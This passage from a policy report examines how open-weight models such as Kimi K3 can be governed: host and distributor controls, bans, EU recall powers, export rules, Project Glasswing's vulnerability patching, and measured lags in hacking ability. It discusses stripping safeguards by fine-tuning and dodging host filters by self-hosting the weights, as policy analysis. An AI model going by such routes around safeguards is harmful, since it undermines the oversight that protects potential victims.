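Developers use a design called mixture of experts to make models of this size cheaper to run. Most of K3's weights belong to 896 groups, known as experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion weights are active at a time. This reduces computation, but the set of experts changes from token to token, so the program normally keeps all 2.8 trillion weights in fast memory. Dell's copy of the model card lists one compatible machine, a server with Nvidia B300 processors. Each processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, and K3's weights alone fill five or six of them. Such servers cost several hundred thousand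 dollars.

Most people who use K3 will therefore send their requests to a company that runs it for them. Nvidia, for example, says it offers a trial version under its own terms of service. Although the model is open, a hosting company can filter requests, close accounts and improve its safeguards for all its customers at once, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

No single company controls all the hosts, though, so if one blocks hacking requests, a customer can move to another that does not. Moonshot has some influence, because its licence requires certain companies that sell access to K3 to sign a separate agreement, TechInformed reports. Moonshot could make safeguards a condition of those agreements. The licence terms TechInformed describes are mostly commercial, such as a duty to display Moonshot's branding above a certain number of users or amount of revenue.

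A skilled attacker can also avoid a host's filters by renting servers and loading the weights himself. The cloud company knows who is paying for the machines but does not normally read what runs on them. It could notice a stolen credit card, or cut off a customer when the police ask. The need for servers and these checks make K3 harder to misuse than a model that runs on a laptop, particularly for people with little money or skill.

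The protection will weaken over time because computers get cheaper and developers can compress a large model or train a smaller one on its answers. The file's size does little to prevent copying, since a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer 1.4 terabytes in a little over three hours.

### Pressure on hosts and distributors

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks governments can use this dependence on large companies. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the United States should test open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. Most people would need a site like Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law applies to all these companies. He compares such a ban with laws against guns and child abuse imagery,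 which reduce harm although some people break them.

His opponents say that a ban would stop honest companies while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly supports both sides. Volunteers restored a copy within about ten days of Runway deleting the model, but Hugging Face allowed it, and no government had made distribution a crime. A ban covering every large American host would be stronger than Runway's deletion. K3's size would also make a ban more effective, because anyone who found a copy would still need the hardware to run it.

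Chinese hosts are the main weakness in the plan, since an American order would not bind them. MacCarthy accepts this and wants the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on a narrow list of dangers. Without that cooperation, people outside the United States and Americans willing to break the law could use the banned model on foreign servers.

According to MacCarthy, the government's voluntary safety review apparently excluded all open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and others had campaigned for them. One argument for the exclusion is that regulators learn little from testing a model if users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that this doesn't justify the exclusion, because people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. His reply is stronger for accidents and casual misuse than for determined attackers. A reviewer concerned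 about attackers could test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Export controls would work through the same companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on the weights themselves would come too late. An American rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of some powerful models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it four months later.

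### Banning a model from government use

A government can also refuse to use a model in its own work. In February 2025, for example, Australia ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Governments can extend such rules to their suppliers through contracts, which may persuade a large software company to avoid the model in all its products.

Procurement bans are quick and protect the state's own systems, but they usually address the worry that a hosted Chinese service would send official data to China. A department that runs K3 on its own servers does not have that problem, though it might still worry about hidden faults in the model. A ban on official use also does not stop a criminal from using K3 against a hospital.

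Wider bans would affect many ordinary businesses. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to follow if the United States tightens restrictions on Chinese AI, because British firms that cannot afford the large American companies' fees would suffer most. It cites the investment firm A16Z's estimate that 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A16Z invests in such start-ups, so it has an interest in the question, but K3's popularity makes widespread reliance on Chinese models plausible.

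### What a recall could mean

The European Union has the broadest formal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a model's provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and can make its promises binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

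The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models, and those definitions are a reasonable guide for models too. Withdrawal means preventing a product still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Moonshot could do much of this with K3 by deleting its pages on Hugging Face and similar sites, closing its own service to Europeans and ending its agreements with hosting companies. Other people's copies would remain online until the sites removed them.

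Recall is defined as any measure that aims to get a system users already have returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. Returning K3 would not remove it from use, because the sender can keep a copy of the file. Moonshot cannot disable K3 on other people's machines, because the weights run without connecting to the company. Only someone who holds a copy can take that copy out of service.

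A recall of K3 would mostly be a public request. Many European companies would follow it, because their lawyers, insurers and customers would ask why they were still running a recalled model. Moonshot could notify the hosting companies it has agreements with, but not people who downloaded the weights anonymously, and someone using K3 for crime would ignore the notice. Car recalls are easier because registers record who owns each car, and owners want the defect fixed.

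Because the definition covers measures "aiming to achieve" these results, a company could perhaps satisfy the Commission by making a serious effort, even if most copies survived. The Commission could also pursue some of the people who changed the model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), someone who alters a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks can become its provider under the EU's rules, with duties of their own.

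The Commission probably has more influence before a model's weights are published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, because open weights are difficult to monitor afterwards. A company that expects to sell in Europe has a reason to do that work early if the Commission can later fine it or order its model off the market.

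### The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047

California's legislature considered the same problem in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully and promptly.

Open-source developers objected to early drafts of the bill because they had no way to shut down copies of their models on other people's computers. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it. In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and any copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. A company that published its weights could meet this requirement by switching off its own servers, even if copies were still running elsewhere.

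The change made the duty possible to fulfil but removed most of its value for open-weight models. The bill dealt with published models mainly through other duties. Developers would have had to test for the risk that a model, or a modified version of it, could cause mass casualties or comparable disasters, and they would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them.

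The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large amounts of computing to check the identity of any customer using enough to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. This could have stopped someone from training a powerful model on rented computers, but it would probably not have affected someone running K3, which takes far less computing than training it.

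Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown duty. K3 illustrates Newsom's point about size, since no Chinese model released by October 2026 is thought to have passed the 10^26 threshold.

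### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large language model, including its weights, if it met any one of three tests:

1. *Computing.* The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
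2. *Size.* It has at least two trillion weights.
3. *Rank.* It is among the world's ten best on public evaluations, which can measure such things as overall performance, a special skill or how much people use it.

K3 meets the second test. ChinaTalk (2026) counts only three other Chinese models since mid-2024 that meet it, and expects several companies to pass two trillion with their next releases. But a developer could stay just under that figure, and rankings often differ on which models are in the top ten.

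According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ministries would ban some exports outright, including AI technology that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools that help find software flaws would need a licence.

The draft rules would not recall K3, because they exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or published papers. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot's date for releasing the K3.1 Pro weights, 4 November, fell before the consultation ended on 15 November, though the company has not linked the two.

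Future open-weight models might not face much of an obstacle either. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports a ministry spokesperson's statement that open-source releases would get immediate clearance when the developer filed for it. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute finds it unclear what that would mean in practice. If officials approve every filing automatically, the government will have a record of each release but will not have examined it for danger. ChinaTalk reads the controls on large models mainly as protection for Chinese companies' intellectual property, which would explain why the controls don't include a test of how harmful a model is.

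Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the controls as still only a proposal on 3 December. One part, which has applied since 16 October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, including exports already under way. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, says this requirement covers licensing model weights to users abroad. It stresses that registration is not permission, and that the planned easier treatment of open-source releases will not take effect until the final rules do.

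It is less clear whether a company must register when it simply posts weights on a public website. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-source releases. Akin says it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

### A developer of open models asks for stricter limits

In November 2026 Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, published a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote it for models at or near the frontier. Their starting point is that a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, though it can always publish them later. Z.ai's reputation rests partly on its open weights, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

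Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. The developer of a hosted model can release it with a somewhat dangerous ability because it can monitor users, block requests and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, those protections no longer apply, and more people can misuse the same ability.

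They ask developers to weigh four things together. Three determine the danger: what the model can do after a well-equipped attacker has retrained it, who could realistically use it, and where people might run it. The fourth is how well society can withstand the harm, for instance through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model might be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable in a few years, when defences have improved.

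K3's size affects who could use it. According to the framework, only well-resourced groups can retrain and run the largest models, but one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the result. Other people can then use the altered model without any skill of their own.

After testing, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

- *Green.* The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that people have deliberately made harmful. The developer can publish the weights.
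- *Yellow.* The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer can release the model in stages, give access to approved researchers, or host it while deciding about the weights.
- *Red.* The model crosses a line that the developer regards as unacceptable, for example in biological weapons or hacking. The developer suspends the release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Approved security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a hosted service, and the company published the weights last. The delay gave testers a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still correct them for everyone. Moonshot also hosted K3 before publishing its weights, but it set the publication date in advance, and that date did not depend on what testers found.

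The framework has weaknesses. It does not specify how much lower the thresholds for open models should be, so two companies could apply it to the same model and reach different decisions. It is voluntary, and a company that wants to publish a model decides for itself which zone the model belongs in. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because they find no substantial evidence that open weights make that risk worse than hosted models do. They also accept marginal risk as a reason for lighter checks on models well below the frontier, though they note that such risks can accumulate.

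The framework would have required testing K3 after retraining it for hacking, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The institutes tested the model as Moonshot offered it and reported no such attempt. K3 scored well below the leading American models, which might have put it in the green zone. But it had completed a network attack without any special training, and a team with expert data could perhaps have made it considerably better at hacking.

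If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework offers no way to recall it and instead directs the developer to measures in the wider ecosystem. Distribution sites and hosting companies can check who their customers are and monitor use, which Tse and colleagues describe as the main remaining controls. They also take society's defences into account, so a government that cannot withdraw a model can still reduce the harm by making its likely targets harder to attack.

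## Project Glasswing and repairing the targets instead of the model

Software makers can patch the programs that people might attack with an open-weight model, even though nobody can patch the copies of the model that people have downloaded. This is the best remaining form of the repair-later argument. If defenders fix the software flaws in banks, browsers and power stations, a criminal who later downloads a model that is good at hacking will find fewer flaws to exploit. Defenders can do that only if they get such a model before everyone else and have time to use it. Anthropic has been trying this since April 2026 in a programme called Project Glasswing.

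### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. The company gave access to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, a system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it.

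Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June the company predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It then added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In August it opened Mythos 5 to more security teams and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

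### Thousands of flaws and hundreds of fixes

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. In an update that day, Anthropic reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla writes Firefox and sends updates straight to its users, so it could do the whole repair itself.

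Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, but it had to ask the maintainers, the people who look after the code, to fix them. Claude first lists possible flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each one, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the raw findings instead, and Anthropic sends those without the outside check. The maintainers normally have 90 days to release a fix before Anthropic publishes the details.

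| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026), and the November figures from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for the project. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers released 532 patches in the 164 days between the two counts, or roughly three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

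That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reported flaws are not real and Anthropic may miss some of the fixes. It also leaves out the flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported. After a project patches its own code, users still have to install the patch, and Anthropic does not count how many have.

### What slowed the repairs

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been fixed, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones the company had reported by then. Anthropic said the number of fixes was low because most maintainers were still within the 90-day window, it had probably missed some fixes, and the people who had to do the work were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down.

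Many of these projects are very small. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a report on 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), a developer of Gentoo, a version of Linux, says projects are being flooded with vulnerability reports. Even after someone discards the junk, a maintainer has to judge how serious each remaining report is and whether the proposed fix is correct or breaks something else. That often depends on how other people use the program, which the maintainer may not know.

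The reports also vary in quality. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool that a huge number of programs use, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Claude also tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

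Anthropic reports much better accuracy, with the outside firms confirming 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. The firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total. In October Anthropic released a tool that lets maintainers scan their own projects and sort the results. This removes the wait for an outside firm but gives more work to maintainers, who were already short of time.

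Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the project has achieved far less than Anthropic suggested. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 on its dashboard. Garrity noticed a similar mismatch in September, and Anthropic's definitions do not explain it. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it competes for the same customers' attention, but anyone can check its count against the ledger. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), published in the spring, that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has since published much more of that data.

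Companies that repair their own code have done better, since they do not need to persuade a volunteer to read a report. Anthropic reports that in three weeks business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Glasswing has therefore worked best for organisations like Mozilla that already controlled the code and the update channel, and least well for shared code like Log4j, which few people maintain and many copy.

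### How long defenders have

All this work has to fit into the preparation time, the interval before a capability of hosted models reaches open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of this interval for hacking in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each it looked for the hosted model with a similar score and counted the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test:

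- *Narrow tasks.* These are 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen are within reach of someone with a technical background and little security experience, and eight usually need an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model got five attempts at every problem.
- *Cyber ranges.* These are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. They include the 32-step company network on which the institute later tested Kimi K3.

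On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks and did worse on the network. AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

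AISI trusts its results on the narrow tasks more because it has many of those tasks and only a few networks. When a model gets stuck partway through a network, the testers also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. They made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do slightly better, and the true lag may be a little shorter.

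Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though each would be less likely to succeed.

Estimates for general ability are similar. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half as large as it is, because open-weight models fall further behind on private tests. AISI uses its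 own tasks, so this objection applies less to its figure.

None of these figures is a forecast of how long it will take an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview. AISI says that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It says open-weight developers may or may not repeat those jumps at the usual pace. If the lag held, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would have been released between early August and early November 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well short of the best American models.

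### One flaw, day by day

Suppose a new hosted model finds a serious flaw in an open-source program on the day the model is released, and the maintainers hear about the flaw at once. The table combines Anthropic's average of two weeks for a patch, the delay in a recent Linux case described below, and the median of 43 days that organisations took in 2025 to install fixes for flaws already under attack.

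| Day | Event | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hosted model finds the flaw | Everyone who runs the program |
| 15 | The maintainers release a patch | Everyone who has not installed it |
| 30 | Companies that include the program in their own products pass the patch on | Their customers, and users of products whose makers have not acted |
| 73 | A typical organisation finishes installing it | Slower organisations, and machines nobody knew contained the program |
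| 120 | An open-weight model of equal skill arrives, if the lag is four months | The same |
| 210 | The model arrives, if the lag is seven months | Fewer slow organisations, but still devices that no longer get updates |

In this example, a typical organisation finishes 47 days before the open-weight model arrives on the shorter estimate and 137 days before on the longer one, so giving defenders the model first has a real benefit. But the calculation starts on the best possible day, when the hosted model appears, and Claude was still adding thousands of candidates to Anthropic's list in October. If a reviewer needs three months to get to the flaw, the same organisation finishes around day 163. An open-weight model that arrives after four months would by then have been available for 43 days.

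The Linux case shows how this happens. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in how Linux sets up internet connections. It had been there since version 4.4, and an attacker could exploit it remotely without logging in. The repair took four lines of code. The Linux developers released it in mid-October 2026, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux to businesses, still listed their versions as vulnerable, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who had stopped WannaCry, found about 2.1 million servers that might be vulnerable and saw other people scanning the internet for them. If an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, it would have arrived a week after 31 October.

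Attackers do not have to wait for an equally skilled model, either. The patch shows them where the flaw was, and using a known flaw is easier than finding one, so a weaker model may be enough. In the example, the dangerous period for many machines therefore begins on day 15, when the fix becomes public, and lasts until their owners install it.

Administrators could protect their Linux servers before the patch arrived by turning off the feature that exposed the flaw or by blocking a rare type of network traffic. Anthropic recommends similar measures that do not depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that reveal an intruder. These measures matter most for devices that will never get a patch, like the cameras Mirai infected, because their owners or internet providers can at least keep attackers from reaching them.

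Finding flaws is also becoming cheaper. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux for flaws that turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. Hackaday reports that the model built 948 working attacks in ten days for about $1.2 million. Over the same period, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of this kind. OpenAI is reporting its findings and offering patches, starting with the most serious flaws, but someone else with a comparable model could keep the flaws secret.

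### When the targets are people

Dario Amodei's worry about biology, in Anthropic's July reply on open weights, rests on the fact that people, unlike software, can't be sent an update. He thinks a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccines, to show how slow even a good defence would be.

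The Covid-19 vaccine programme was very fast by the standards of medicine. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, but by the end of 2021 only about half the world's people had completed a course. A vaccine's developer also has to prove that it is safe and make billions of doses, and health workers have to deliver each dose to a person willing to take it. Deaths in the meantime can't be reversed, unlike the loss of files that a company has backed up.

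Amodei's argument depends on how much a model helps someone who wants to cause such an outbreak. Defenders of open weights reply that it helps little, because the scientific literature is already public and hands-on skill is the harder part. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival open-weight models partly supports them, but it relied on written questions, so it does not show whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

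The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, which is no meaningful difference.

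The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of virologists. Only about nine of the 153 people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It did not include trained biologists, who might have basic laboratory skills but lack one piece of knowledge. Participants had a few weeks, while a determined group might have years. The results also do not settle the question for later models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

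Companies added biology safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution and did not claim to have shown that a novice could succeed. These safeguards depend on the developer hosting the model so that it can watch for suspicious requests. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that this kind of detection ends when people can run models on their own computers, and that governments can no longer rely mainly on methods borrowed from nuclear weapons control.

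Both sides could be right, since today's open-weight models may add little to the danger and a later one may add a lot. Vaccines take so long to make that governments would have to start preparing while the evidence of danger was still weak. They can wait longer in computer security, where a maintainer may fix a flaw two weeks after hearing about it.

### The case for adapting

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that enough people would try them. But she disagrees with those, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who conclude that governments must indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

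Her reason is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Building the best current model always takes enormous computing power, so governments can track who is doing it. But a criminal only needs a model good enough for his attack. According to Toner, something that needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. Governments would have to watch more and more people, and would still miss some.

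She therefore wants governments to treat the end of the interval as a deadline. For computer security, she suggests a large programme to help operators of power grids and similar systems change their practices, new defensive tools built with the best available models, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biology, she suggests checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier, and developing treatments that work against many viruses at once. She calls these ideas sketches because she is not an expert in either field.

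A vaccine is like a patch, because scientists can usually make it only once they know which virus to expect. By contrast, stockpiled masks and customer checks at laboratories work against viruses nobody has seen yet, much as the firewall in Windows XP protected machines that lacked the latest patch. Governments could put these measures in place before an open-weight model becomes dangerous, and the measures would also help against natural outbreaks.

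Earlier papers made a similar case. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls for work on adaptation alongside attempts to limit what models can do. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides the measures into those meant to prevent a harmful use, defend against it when it happens, or repair the consequences. Its example is AI-written scam emails, which society can respond to at each stage without access to the scammer's model. Prosecuting scammers might deter people from sending the emails. A bank may stop a theft by calling the customer before making an unusual transfer, or limit the damage afterwards by refunding the money.

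The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that stopping the spread of models relies on a single chokepoint, so one failure there defeats the whole policy, while adaptation distributes defences across society. It also warns that governments that neglect these defences may later feel forced to impose harsher, less effective restrictions.

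Glasswing's results expose a weakness in this argument. Defences spread across society depend on thousands of people doing their part, and many of them are as busy as the maintainers of open-source code. A government cannot order a volunteer to review 200 bug reports the way it can order a laboratory to check its customers. Adaptation also does little for victims of AI misuse who have no flaw to repair, such as the woman whose childhood photographs offenders used to train image models and the girls whose classmates made fake nudes of them.

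Toner does not rule out slowing the spread of models for a time. She supports keeping the strongest new models private while open-weight versions follow months or years later, because this gives defenders more time to prepare. Better forecasts also give them more time, since they can begin before the capability exists. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to an AI system that escaped its developers' control.

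### Signs that the interval is too short

Toner admits that the interval may be too short. AI might advance so fast that several new dangers arrive together, or the operators of critical systems might find their practices very hard to change. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking. Such a technique would end the preparation time without any new release, because people could apply it to weights they already have.

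Governments can check for trouble in computer security by comparing two numbers that organisations already collect: the time from a hosted model's appearance to the installation of fixes for the flaws it finds, and the time by which open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. The lag was four to seven months in July and had been shrinking. The time to install fixes is still unknown for most of the flaws Claude has found, because most have no patch. If the number of unrepaired flaws keeps growing while the lag shrinks, defenders are using their head start to learn about flaws they will not fix before open-weight models catch up.

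Attacks would be more direct evidence. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which is what Glasswing is for. If Garrity is right, attacks on these flaws will stay rare even after an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview. If Glasswing's early warning has been protecting people, attacks should rise then, first against systems that still lack the patch.

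The corresponding test in biology would be another laboratory trial, using current models with their safeguards removed. If novices with an open-weight model completed the tasks far more often than those without one, the time to prepare for that skill would be over, and any defence that takes years to build would come too late. If they did no better, governments would have more time but would need to repeat the trial for each new generation of models. Active Site's trial ran for three months in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results became public in early 2026, developers had replaced the models it tested.
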